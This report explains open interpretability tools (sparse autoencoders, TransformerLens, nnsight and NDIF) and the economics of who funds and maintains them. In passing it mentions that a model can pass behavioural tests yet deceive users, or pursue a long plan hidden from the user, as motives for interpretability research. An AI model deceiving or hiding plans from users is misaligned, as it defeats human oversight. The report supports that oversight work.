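# Open interpretability and safety tools: what frontier AI developers release and what independent groups build

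## What open interpretability tools consist of, and who might be expected to pay for them

Open interpretability and safety tools are the software, trained components, data and hosted services that researchers can use, without paying the supplier, to examine how an AI model works or test how it behaves. Their users include university laboratories, nonprofits, start-ups, public bodies and AI companies. Some of the tools come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In this report, these are mainly Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Other tools come from independent groups, which don't train frontier models and may consist of a single person. The balance between the two matters because researchers who rely on a free tool also rely on its supplier's reasons for giving it away, which can change.

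Frontier AI developers and independent groups also collaborate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a research agenda for the field by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the start-up Goodfire.

### What researchers look for inside a model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The residual stream is the running list that connects the layers. Each layer reads from it, performs a computation and adds the result back. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, the stream's content at any depth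 therefore equals the token's starting representation plus everything earlier layers have added. This lets researchers study what each layer contributed. Within a layer, attention components mostly carry information from one token to another, while the other main component, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information at each token and often supplies stored facts.

Anyone who has a model's parameters, the numbers fixed during training, can compute all of these activations, but someone who uses the model only through a company's chat window sees only its input and output text. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are therefore the only large models whose internals most outside researchers can study.

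Interpretability research tries to find out what information a model's activations hold and how the model uses it to produce an output. Much of the motive is safety, because a model can pass every behavioural test and still fail, or deceive its users, in a situation the tests did not cover. Researchers hope that internal evidence will give earlier warning, but they are still some way from achieving this. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation of one mechanism often leaves out others that produce the same behaviour, that most methods for tracing a computation explain only one token at a time, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

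### A sparse autoencoder, by example

Reading an activation one number at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction (a pattern spread across many numbers) and letting the patterns overlap. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed meanings can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need.

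A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate the patterns mixed together in a model's activations. Suppose a model processes the sentence "The ferry to Lisbon was late", and its activation at "Lisbon" is a list of 2,000 numbers, none of which means much alone. The sparse autoencoder might represent that list as "city" at strength 6, "Portugal" at strength 4 and "destination of a journey" at strength 2, with the thousands of other entries in its learned set at zero. Multiplying each of the three patterns by its strength and adding the results gives roughly the original 2,000 numbers. Each entry in the learned set is called a latent, though many papers use "feature" for much the same thing.

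Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without specifying concepts, such as Portugal, in advance. They run a large body of text through the model, collect the activations, and train the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation closely while using few latents. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a latent is strongest and proposes a label. Researchers can test the label by raising or lowering the latent and checking whether the model's output changes as the label would suggest.

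The result is useful but imperfect. In the Lisbon example, the "city" latent might stay at zero because the more specific "Portugal" latent has taken over its role, so a researcher using the "city" latent to find every mention of a city would miss this one. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce different latents. A sparse autoencoder is also trained for one location in one model, so each new model requires new training, a recurring cost that ordinary software does not have.

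### Five layers of shared infrastructure

A doctoral student who wants to find out what inside a model leads it to refuse a request first needs an open-weight model, such as one of Google's Gemma models. She also needs an access library, such as the well-known TransformerLens, to read and change the model's activations while it runs. She could train her own sparse autoencoders, but a ready-made trained artefact saves her the work and the computing bill. Google DeepMind has published a large collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma models, called Gemma Scope. On a hosting platform such as Neuronpedia, she can look up a latent in her browser and read the passages that activate it. If she alters the model, she needs a behavioural testing tool to check whether it now refuses less. Such a tool poses a set of tasks and scores the answers. One example is Inspect, from the UK government's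 AI Security Institute, which also works on models whose parameters are secret because it needs no activations.

The five layers require very different resources. An open-weight model requires a training run that few organisations can afford. A library mainly takes people's time, first to write it and then to maintain it for years as new models appear and old code stops working with them. Trained artefacts require both computing power and skill, and a platform has monthly bills. A single figure for "the tools that large developers provide" would therefore add together things that have little in common.

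### Who released a tool, who built it and who paid

Different groups can release, build and host the same interpretability tool. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for drawing attribution graphs, which show which latents influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Anthropic released the library, and participants in its Fellows programme led the project in collaboration with an outside organisation, Decode Research. Neuronpedia, which hosts the interactive version, names two of the Fellows as Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. The library runs on open-weight models, whose training other organisations paid for.

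This tool counts as Anthropic's if tools are counted by who released them. Counting by author requires deciding whether a Fellow is an insider and how much credit to give Decode Research. Attribution had become even harder by August 2025, when Neuronpedia reported joint work on circuit analysis by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research.

The name on a tool's announcement does not show who funded it. A company can pay outsiders to write code published under their own names, a foundation or science ministry can pay a university laboratory, and a researcher can write a library unpaid in her evenings. Whether a tool still works in three years depends on the funder's interests, so the economics of free goods is useful here.

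### Free tools as public goods

A free tool comes close to what economists call a public good. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) describes such a good as having at least one of two properties: nobody can feasibly stop non-payers from using it, and supplying it to one more person costs little or nothing. A published software library has both properties, but a service that runs large models on its own machines has neither in full, because the operator can require a password and each user takes up computing time.

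The American economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that members of a large group have a reason to free-ride on public goods, enjoying them while leaving others to pay. When each member's share of the benefit is tiny, no one has a reason to pay voluntarily, so states levy taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership. In a small group, however, one member may value the good enough to pay for it alone.

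Suppose a tool costs 100 to build and is worth 150 to one large firm and 20 to each of ten small groups. The firm gains 50 by building it alone, while a small group that did so would lose 80. The ten groups together value the tool at 200 and could cover the cost with 10 apiece, but each would rather let the others pay, and all ten do best to wait for the firm. So the firm pays the whole cost and receives 150 of a total benefit of 350, about 43 per cent. Now suppose a fuller version would cost another 100 and be worth 40 more to the firm and 10 more to each group. Nobody builds it, even though the extra benefit of 140 exceeds the extra cost, because neither the firm nor any single group would get back what it spent.

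Olson and Zeckhauser derived both results for military alliances. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same costs but value defence differently. In the simplest version of the model, Big Atlantis buys exactly what it would have bought alone, and Little Atlantis buys nothing. The result is weaker once the model allows for the other spending that each country has already given up, but the larger ally still pays more than its share. In NATO in 1964, the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7 per cent. Across the fourteen members they listed, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which is a real but loose relation from one alliance in one year.

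Portugal is the worst misfit in Olson and Zeckhauser's data. It had the second-smallest economy of the fourteen but the second-highest rate of defence spending, at 7.7 per cent. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and the forces it raised for that war also added to NATO's strength. Olson and Zeckhauser's general qualification is that members contribute more when they gain such private benefits from contributing, which reduces both the shortfall and the lopsidedness.

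In this theory, a member is "large" if it values the good highly in absolute terms, which usually goes with wealth but need not. Looking back on the work, Zeckhauser (2015) offered the rule of thumb that, other things equal, a player twice as big benefits twice as much. Other things are often unequal in research. A small laboratory whose every paper depends on a certain library may value it more than a company with a thousand times the revenue does, and the laboratory is then the large member. This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute, since one can always say after the fact that whoever built the tool must have valued it most.

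A bigger difficulty in applying the argument to software is that a company can build an interpretability tool without benefiting anyone else, whereas an alliance member that deters a common enemy automatically protects its neighbours. In the example above, the firm still gets its 150 if it keeps the tool on its own servers, but the ten groups get nothing. Olson's argument can explain why the firm would build the tool, but not why it would publish it.

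### Why people give code away

Economists faced this puzzle in the 1990s, when volunteers and companies were giving away software that whole industries depended on. In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) asked why thousands of skilled programmers would contribute unpaid to a public good, and attributed this mostly to ordinary self-interest. They studied the Apache web server, the programming language Perl and the mail-routing program Sendmail.

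In each case, the developers first built the software for their own use. Brian Behlendorf ran *Wired* magazine's web server on free software from the University of Illinois, and grew frustrated when its maintainers were slow to take up suggestions. He and six other developers began to pool their fixes, which became Apache. By September 1999 it ran on 55 per cent of publicly visible web servers. The founders didn't have to wait for someone with more to gain, because the fixes solved problems they already had at work.

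The second motive is reputation. Published code shows a programmer's ability far better than a CV entry about a closed product, and it can lead to job offers or venture capital. Lerner and Tirole reason that this signal is strongest where the right audience can see the work, where effort makes a visible difference and where the result is a good indicator of talent. They also note that governments and nonprofits had subsidised some projects. Grants matter for Olson's argument because a grant-maker pays without being a user, and so isn't waiting for other users to pay.

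A company gains by releasing code if the release raises its profit on other products by more than the code would have earned if sold. Frontier developers sell access to models and seldom sell interpretability tools, so releasing the tools costs them little revenue. In return, outside researchers may study their models and apply for jobs already trained in their methods. Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold anything that would expose the workings of the models they sell. Lerner and Tirole did not expect companies to subsidise open code very much. A company that does so captures only part of the benefit, so companies free-ride on one another too, unless they form a consortium.

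Some work, such as writing documentation, making interfaces easy to use, supporting users and maintaining compatibility with older versions, attracts nobody because it brings little prestige. The people it helps have little influence over the careers of those who do it. Perl's supporters tried to set up an institute partly to get such work done, but the attempt failed.

Lerner and Tirole called their study preliminary, and its three cases were all successes. It leaves out projects that nobody started or that died after a year, so it is better evidence on why people contribute than on whether they contribute enough. Theory does not settle whether they contribute enough. Esteban and Ray (2001) report a view, opposed to Olson's, that larger groups supply more of a fully public good because one member's use takes nothing from another's. Lerner and Tirole, however, cite a model of open-source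 production in which adding developers does not necessarily make the software more likely to be written, because each developer has more reason to wait for the others.

### What the two accounts predict for interpretability tools

The two accounts mostly agree about the expensive layers. Open-weight models and large collections of sparse autoencoders can be expected to come from big companies, or from groups with grants large enough to replace a company's funding. The accounts differ on access libraries. If Olson's argument applies here, independent groups will mostly use what the developers provide and build little themselves. On the open-source account, one or two researchers will start a library because they need it for their own work. The library will carry their names and may help them get a job at one of the companies. Hosting platforms are harder to explain on the open-source account,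 because running one takes money for servers as well as enthusiasm.

The accounts also differ on where the gaps will be. In Olson's account, supply stops once the largest beneficiary has what it wants. Tools that matter mainly to outsiders, such as support for another company's models or tools for auditing a developer from outside, should then be scarce unless a public body pays. If Lerner and Tirole are right, new and visible work should be plentiful and maintenance neglected, whoever the supplier is. A developer's release would get a burst of attention, then few updates once its authors had moved on to the next paper. Which pattern holds depends partly on whether one counts releases, authors, money, use or maintenance.

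Both sets of predictions assume that tools are costly to build, which is no longer true of some tools. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability application with current AI models often takes only a few dollars and a well-written prompt, but that the resulting applications are hard to find and nobody has organized them. Their post appeared on the blog of Neuronpedia, a platform that would benefit if people looked for these tools there, but the arithmetic supports them. If the cost in the example falls from 100 to 10, each of the ten small groups gains by building the tool for itself, and they will probably produce ten incompatible versions. Training sparse autoencoders on a large model has not become similarly cheap, because it still requires computing power that a good prompt can't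 replace.

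## TransformerLens: a library begun by one researcher

TransformerLens is a free Python library for reading and changing the activations of an open-weight model while it runs. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, and two software engineers have maintained it, one after the other, since 2024. Its creation closely fits Lerner and Tirole's account of open-source software, but its maintenance is harder to explain with either their account or Olson's.

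### Hook points, the cache and hook functions

A language model normally returns its predictions and discards the activations it computed to make them. TransformerLens puts a named "hook point" on every internal activation. For example, "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre" refers to the residual stream just before the first layer, which is numbered zero. In GPT-2 Small, the 12-layer OpenAI model used in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, this activation is a list of 768 numbers for each token.

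With one command, a researcher can run the model and cache all of these activations, then look up any of them by name. To change an activation, she writes a short Python function, called a hook function, that returns a replacement for the model to use in the rest of the run. In the notebook, Nanda uses a hook function to disable one of the twelve attention heads in the first layer (attention heads are the parallel units that carry information between tokens). On a sentence from the abstract of the GPT-2 paper, this raises the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each next token, from 3.999 to 5.453. The head therefore helps the model predict that sentence, though the test doesn't show how.

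PyTorch, the programming framework TransformerLens is built on, has its own hooks, but they act on the input or output of a whole layer, whereas a hook point gives access to the steps inside one. Hooks stay attached until someone removes them, so if an experiment crashes halfway, the next one may run on an altered model without the researcher noticing. TransformerLens has a command that removes all hooks.

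### One experiment on GPT-2, step by step

Activation patching is a way to find where a model holds a particular piece of information at each stage of a run. Nanda credits the technique to Kevin Meng and David Bau. In his example, John and Mary go to a store, and the prompt ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the sensible next word is "John". A second prompt changes only the giver, from "Mary" to "John", so the sensible next word becomes "Mary".

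GPT-2 gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The experiment subtracts the logit for "Mary" from the logit for "John". On the first prompt the difference is 4.276, which makes "John" about 72 times as probable as "Mary". On the second it is −2.738, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John". The model can evidently do the task, since it favors the correct name on both prompts.

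The researcher saves the activations from the first prompt and then runs the second prompt with a single alteration. At one layer and one token position, a hook function overwrites the 768 numbers of the residual stream with the numbers saved from the first run. If the logit difference stays near −2.738, the copied numbers did not carry the information that decides the answer. If it rises to 4.276, they carried all of it. Nanda puts the result on a simple scale:

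score = (patched difference + 2.738) / (4.276 + 2.738)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the first prompt's answer. A patched difference of 0.769 would score 0.5.

She repeats this for each of the 12 layers and each token position, which takes about 200 runs. In the early layers, only the position of the changed name matters, because the two prompts are identical everywhere else. The information stays at that position until attention heads in layers 7 and 8 copy it to the final token, where the model uses it to choose a name.

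The method depends on changing only one word. Any prompt sets off many processes inside a model at once. *How to think about activation patching* argues that two nearly identical prompts share most of these processes, so the patch isolates whatever depends on the name. GPT-2 Small also favors "John" over "Mary" by about 1.3 logits, whatever the prompt. This preference adds the same amount to all the differences, so the subtraction in the formula removes it from the score.

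The experiment maps where the information goes, which is far from explaining how the model does the task. The explanation that researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, worked out for GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild* involved 28 attention heads in seven classes. The map can also be blurry. In a tutorial on the library, StefanHex took a prompt about Alex Hart and, at the position of the surname, patched in the residual stream from a prompt about Alex Carroll. GPT-2's preferred completion changed from "Hart" to "Carroll", but the information moved across several layers, whereas in a two-layer model each step happened in a single layer. StefanHex guessed that a model much larger than a task needs adds slight variations on the basic algorithm.

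### An Anthropic design without Anthropic's code

TransformerLens had a predecessor at Anthropic, a frontier developer. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool that Anthropic used at the time for essentially all of its interpretability work. A researcher started a server that held a model, connected to it from a notebook and attached functions to named "probe points". The tool took only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing software. The authors offered to share their experience with other laboratories, but they didn't offer the code, which they described as closely tied to Anthropic's models and infrastructure.

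After leaving Anthropic, Nanda found plenty of good free software for using and training models, but very little for examining their internals, so he wrote his own. He credits Garcon as the inspiration for its core features, including the hook points. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started* page, the library used to be called EasyTransformer. Redwood Research used that earlier version in its study of GPT-2. Anthropic's contribution was therefore a published idea and a former employee who knew how well it worked, neither of which would be included in a count of the code that companies release.

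By 2024 the library needed a new maintainer. Joseph Bloom, the second author in its recommended citation, asked Bryce Meyer to take over. Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience and no research background, began part-time in April. A month later, he reported in *TransformerLens 2.0* that many proposed code changes had been waiting quite some time for a reply. In that first month the project merged about 30 of them, from around 20 contributors.

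Version 2.0 changed little in how the library worked. Its main purpose was to introduce Meyer's promise that from then on only a new major version would break users' code, as updates within version 1 had sometimes done. He also removed some recently added code for sparse autoencoders and directed its users to SAELens, a separate library that Bloom had started.

### The fault that version 3.0 repairs

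Researchers usually download open-weight models from Hugging Face, a company that also publishes the standard code for running them. Instead of using that code, the original TransformerLens had a single transformer implementation of its own, HookedTransformer, which had to fit every architecture (a family of models with the same internal layout). This let researchers run an analysis written for one model on another by changing the model's name. In the demo notebook, Nanda looks for the attention heads that continue repeated text in GPT-2 Small, then runs the same code on a smaller relative, DistilGPT-2.

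Someone had to rewrite each new architecture by hand inside the library, and the rewritten version had to produce the same outputs as the original. If the outputs differed, researchers were studying a slightly different model from the one they intended. The code filled up with switches to handle differences between model families, and Nanda himself called it "a bit of a mess". In 2024, Meyer listed three possible remedies: a general wrapper around Hugging Face's models, plug-ins that outsiders could publish, and configurations that models could share. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the solution.

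TransformerLens adopted the wrapper approach, which Jonah Larson's *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) announced on 17 April under the name TransformerBridge. The bridge runs Hugging Face's own code and adds an adapter for each architecture. The adapter specifies which parts of the model correspond to a small set of standard components, such as attention and normalisation, and the library places its usual hook points on those components. To add a new architecture, contributors now write one adapter instead of rebuilding the whole model, and a set of tests compares the result with Hugging Face's version.

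Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. Version 3.0 started with 48 architectures and 9,000 models, and TransformerLens now covers more than 50 architecture families. The number of architectures is a better measure of progress than the number of models, because one adapter can serve a whole family. Not all supported models have been thoroughly tested. The project keeps a table of which models have passed its checks from end to end, and Larson described the support for Mamba, which is not a transformer, as a rough proof of concept.

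By default, HookedTransformer converted a model's parameters into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse, whereas the bridge leaves them unchanged. The model's predictions are the same either way, but some internal values differ, so TransformerLens 3 has a compatibility mode for repeating earlier analyses. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the next major version will drop HookedTransformer. Code that relies on it will then need either an old version of the library or a rewrite. The alternative library nnsight, described in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), has worked directly on existing PyTorch models from early on.

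### Small grants and a short line of maintainers

Part of the money for TransformerBridge came through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal was $30,000, which would have let Meyer manage the library for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the two months. Nanda declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library and several of his projects would benefit from the work, but said he would gain nothing financially. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year, but did not name the source.

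These sums are tiny relative to how widely the library is used. In a comment supporting the request, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali said that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, and that Meta's research arm owned at least one of them. Meta could easily have paid for the two months. It apparently left others to pay, which looks like the free-riding Olson described, except that in his account the member with the most to gain eventually pays. Nanda could count as that member if his stake is measured by how much he valued the library. But he described the benefit to his own projects as a side effect of helping the field, which makes him more like a grant-maker.

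The library's supply of maintainers is as limited as its funding, and both handovers depended on personal acquaintance. Bloom raised the job with Meyer in conversation, and Meyer introduced the library to Larson, a former colleague. Larson began contributing in autumn 2025 and became primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Version 3.0 came out two months later, after more than a year of design work, mostly by Meyer. If Larson had not been ready to take over, the release would probably have come much later.

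The backlog that Meyer found in 2024 fits Lerner and Tirole's reasoning, which predicts that maintenance will be neglected. What happened afterward fits less well, because two engineers from outside the field took on the tedious work of compatibility and testing, though neither needed a reputation among interpretability researchers to make a living. They still needed pay, or at least spare time, and the library has had no permanent way to provide either.

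### Newer models and larger ones

The usual complaint about TransformerLens is that it suits small, old models and falls behind new ones, and its maintainers largely agree. Meyer found in 2024 that missing models were among the most common frustrations of the users he spoke to, and Larson conceded that support had lagged behind the field while requests for particular models accumulated. The maintainers are addressing this with the bridge. Larson is also building a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft the adapter for a new architecture, and he hopes eventually to automate this work. This is a good approach for models that resemble earlier ones, but a weaker one for unusual designs such as Mamba, because one of the project's main test suites is still built on the assumption that a model has the parts of a transformer.

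Model size is a separate difficulty, and version 3.0 at first made it worse. Models with more than about 7 billion parameters generally need several graphics processors. HookedTransformer could already split a model across them, but the bridge launched without that option, which Larson aimed to restore within three months. Until then, people with large models could use HookedTransformer, which supported fewer architectures, or find their own way to load the model through the bridge.

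Saving every activation also takes a lot of memory. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the attention patterns of GPT-2 Small alone contain 144 million numbers, and doubling the length of the text quadruples that number. Researchers can avoid most of this overhead by saving only the activations they name and stopping the run once they have them.

Nanda's defence was that many important problems need only a small model and an online notebook, and he trained a set of one- to four-layer models for this purpose. The argument is sound for teaching, and ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, has written its interpretability exercises in TransformerLens. It also holds for basic mechanisms that recur in models of many sizes. It is much less convincing for safety research on behaviour that GPT-2 is too weak to show, such as carrying out a long plan while hiding it from the user.

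Anthropic, by contrast, had built Garcon for models too large for a single machine. It divided the model among many processors and saved only the data a researcher asked for. Nanda could recreate the way researchers used Garcon by writing code on his own, but running very large models also requires paying for a cluster of machines.

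## nnsight and NDIF: publicly funded access to large models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free online service that runs large open-weight models and lets researchers read and change their activations from a laptop. A team led by David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, operates it with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Researchers write their experiments with the team's library, nnsight, which also works on models they run themselves. Users of TransformerLens have to find their own machines to run large models.

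### The memory problem

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Nvidia's H100, a common graphics processor for AI research, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the parameters alone takes eleven of them. *NNsight and NDIF*, the paper that presented both systems, puts the practical limit for a laboratory with processors of this kind at about 70 billion parameters. For larger models, researchers have to split the model across several machines and adapt their experimental code to the split.

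Companies that sell access to models avoid this cost per user by letting many customers share the same loaded copies. Queries are cheap, but customers don't get the activations, or the gradients, which show how a small change in an activation would alter the output. The developers surveyed free software for serving open-weight models to many users, such as vLLM, and found that it didn't expose the internals either. Anthropic's Garcon did, but it ran any code a researcher sent, so sharing a copy of the model was unsafe and each user needed a separate one.

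### How far research lagged behind the models

The developers also tried to measure how much large-model research was missing, starting from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability by Javier Ferrando and colleagues. They removed anything published before 2019, along with surveys, tutorials and other papers without experiments on models. They also removed papers that studied only closed-weight, custom-built or non-transformer models, which left 184.

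For each paper, they took the largest model it studied and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. If two public leaderboards both listed a score, they averaged the two. If neither did, which mostly affected older models like BERT, they estimated the score from models of similar size.

In 60.6 per cent of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model studied scored under 40 per cent, although far better open-weight models were available by then. In 2019–2020, the median newly released model had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model studied, and by 2024 it had 10.3 times as many.

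These figures show a gap but not its cause. A researcher might choose GPT-2 because she can't run a larger model, because experiments on it are quick, because earlier studies used it, or because her question doesn't need a larger one, as Nanda argued. The developers claimed only that engineering barriers may be part of the reason. They had an interest in finding a problem because they were building a solution to it, though they published their data and code.

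The sample may also not represent the field, because it comes from one review's reference list, which reflects what that review was meant to illustrate. Excluding papers on closed models removes much of what frontier developers do with their own systems, such as Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The survey therefore shows only how far the open part of interpretability research lagged behind the best models. It also stops in 2024, too early to show whether NDIF has made any difference.

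### How an experiment reaches the server

NDIF separates the experiment from the machine that runs it. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code, and nnsight records it as an intervention graph, which contains the operations and the values that pass between them. A server that already holds the model then runs the graph.

Their example uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three neurons to 10 inverts the meaning of the output, for instance from "truth" to "lie". The experiment runs as follows:

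1. The researcher loads an empty copy of the model on her laptop. It has the name and shape of every component but no parameters, so it needs very little memory.
2. She opens a block of code called a trace and writes two instructions inside it. The first sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 to 10 at the last token, and the second saves the model's output. Nothing runs yet. nnsight gives her placeholders for the activations and records what she does to them.
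3. When the block ends, nnsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF.
4. The server runs the prompt through its own loaded copy of Llama. At layer 16 it overwrites the three neurons, and the later layers continue from the altered values.
5. The server discards each intermediate value as soon as no remaining instruction needs it, and sends back only the output she saved. She then looks up which next token scored highest.

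To run the same experiment on her own machine, she deletes the setting "remote=True" and changes nothing else. The example shows how the code works but is weak evidence about Llama. To argue that these neurons have something to do with falsehood, she would need to try many other prompts and check that setting three randomly chosen neurons to 10 doesn't have the same effect.

More formally, the model's own computation is a graph C, in which V is the set of values and A the set of operations. The experiment is a second, smaller graph C′, with values V′ and operations A′. Two sets of connections join them:

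getters: G ⊆ V × A′  
setters: S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter carries a result back. In the Llama example, a getter fetches the neurons' activations, an operation in C′ replaces three of them with 10, and a setter passes the altered list to the model's next operation.

The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher can't use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 5 has finished by the time layer 20 begins. She can do it in two runs, and nnsight lets her send both together so the first run's activations stay on the server for the second.

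The graph can also contain gradients and training loops. One of the developers' code samples trains a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B, a simple formula for predicting one layer's output from the output of the layer before. Deferred code is awkward to debug because a mistake may surface only when the server runs it. nnsight can do a trial pass with fake activations that have the right shapes but no contents, which catches many errors before the user sends the code to the server.

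The library has since moved away from placeholders. In June 2025, NDIF (2025) announced an early release of version 0.5 that could run any code inside a trace. According to PyPI's *nnsight*, the library's entry in the public index of Python packages, a researcher's code now waits until the model reaches the activation it refers to, then runs on the actual values. This gives her more freedom in what she writes, but she has to refer to activations in the order in which the model reaches them.

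### One loaded copy, many users

NDIF keeps one copy of each model loaded and runs all users' experiments on it. An experiment changes activations only during its own run and can't alter the stored parameters, so the next user gets the original model. Permissions carry over from Hugging Face, which supplies the empty copy in step 1 and lets a company such as Meta decide who may download its model.

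Users of the same model take turns. The developers tested this with up to 100 simulated users, each requesting one layer's activations from Llama 3.1 8B on a prompt of at most 24 tokens. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waits became less predictable. The developers planned to process several users' experiments in one pass, but had not yet done so at the time of the test. Real experiments are often much heavier than these requests, so waits for a large model on a busy day could be considerably longer. NDIF's funders must therefore either buy more machines as it becomes popular or limit access.

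The developers argued that NDIF could share models safely where Garcon could not, because an intervention graph is a record of known operations and Garcon accepted arbitrary code. Version 0.5 weakens that argument. If the server allows users the same freedom that the library now gives them on a laptop, it needs another way to stop one user's code from reaching another's work.

### Speed against a private cluster and Petals

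The developers timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts, on computers reserved for the experiment and through NDIF. These are their average times in seconds for two Llama models:

| Model and step | Reserved computers | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, loading | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, patching | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, loading | 43.6 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, patching | 2.0 | 2.4 |

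NDIF saves loading time because the model is already in memory, but each run takes longer because data has to travel between laptop and server. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the saving of about 43 seconds is gone after roughly 114 patching runs, which is fewer than it takes to patch every layer and token position of even a small model. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the reserved computers are faster overall after nine runs.

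The developers' claim that remote execution is faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more holds only if loading time is included. In their tests of eight of Meta's OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, the patching itself always took longer through NDIF. A researcher with a cluster to herself therefore gains little speed from the service. It is useful to people without a cluster, for whom a half-second delay hardly matters.

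Petals, a free system, instead shares large models by spreading them across volunteers' computers, each of which holds a few layers and passes the activations along. Petals can return the activations between layers, but a researcher who wants to change them must download them, edit them on her own computer and upload the result. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, in a model with 8,192 numbers per token, the activations come to about 10 megabytes each way. Each transfer would take about a sixth of a second at 60 megabytes per second, the network speed in the developers' test.

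The developers ran private copies of NDIF and Petals on a server with one graphics processor. The two performed similarly when running a model unaltered, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it makes the change on the server and can send back just the final measurement. The test favoured NDIF in that Petals was designed mainly for running models without altering them, but it also spared Petals the delays of a real network of volunteers.

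### Tools that build on nnsight

nnsight works on any PyTorch network, including image generators, and leaves the model's original code in place. The cost is that researchers have to know what each model calls its parts. As Dumas explains in *nnterp*, GPT-2's code files its layers under "transformer.h" and Llama's under "model.layers", so an analysis written for one fails on the other. Clément Dumas, an early user of nnsight, wrote nnterp to give all transformers the same names, close to Llama's. It runs quick checks each time someone loads a model, and it comes with ready-made versions of common experiments, such as steering a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations. TransformerLens adopted a similar design, with shared names over Hugging Face's own code, when it released its bridge in 2026.

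pyvene, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2024, takes a more structured approach. The researcher describes an intervention in a configuration, stating which parts of the model to collect or overwrite, and pyvene adds the necessary hooks. Wu also adapted it to run on top of nnsight. In the developers' tests on a single machine, pyvene, nnsight and TransformerLens all took about a third of a second to patch Llama 3.1 8B. TransformerLens needed 21 seconds to load the model and the other two about 6, probably because it converts the parameters into its own format. Speed is therefore a poor reason to choose between them, at least on models of this size.

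Other groups have built nnsight into their own services. Neuronpedia uses it to run several models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), which also thanks Dumas for nnterp. Anthropic's circuit-tracer can now use this publicly funded library too.

### The award and its term

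In 2024, NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern to give US researchers a view inside leading language models that universities could not provide. The grant is 300 times the $30,000 that Meyer sought for TransformerLens, though it also pays for a national training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges. The developers also thank Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, for supporting some of them.

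According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, NSF had committed $6,191,643 to the award (number IIS-2408455) by August 2025, up from an initial $1,609,400. That is about two thirds of the announced sum, a third of the way through an agreement that runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. The money comes in stages, so the remaining $2.8 million may not have been due yet, but the public record would look the same if NSF had quietly cut the award.

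The project appears to have kept its support. The award was still marked as ongoing in August 2025. NSF later featured NDIF in *NAIRR at 2 years*, its review of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing time. The library is still getting updates, and PyPI verified version 0.8.4 in November 2026. None of this is a commitment beyond April 2028. If the money stopped then, nnsight would still work on people's own machines and the server software would remain free for another institution to run, but someone would have to provide the computers.

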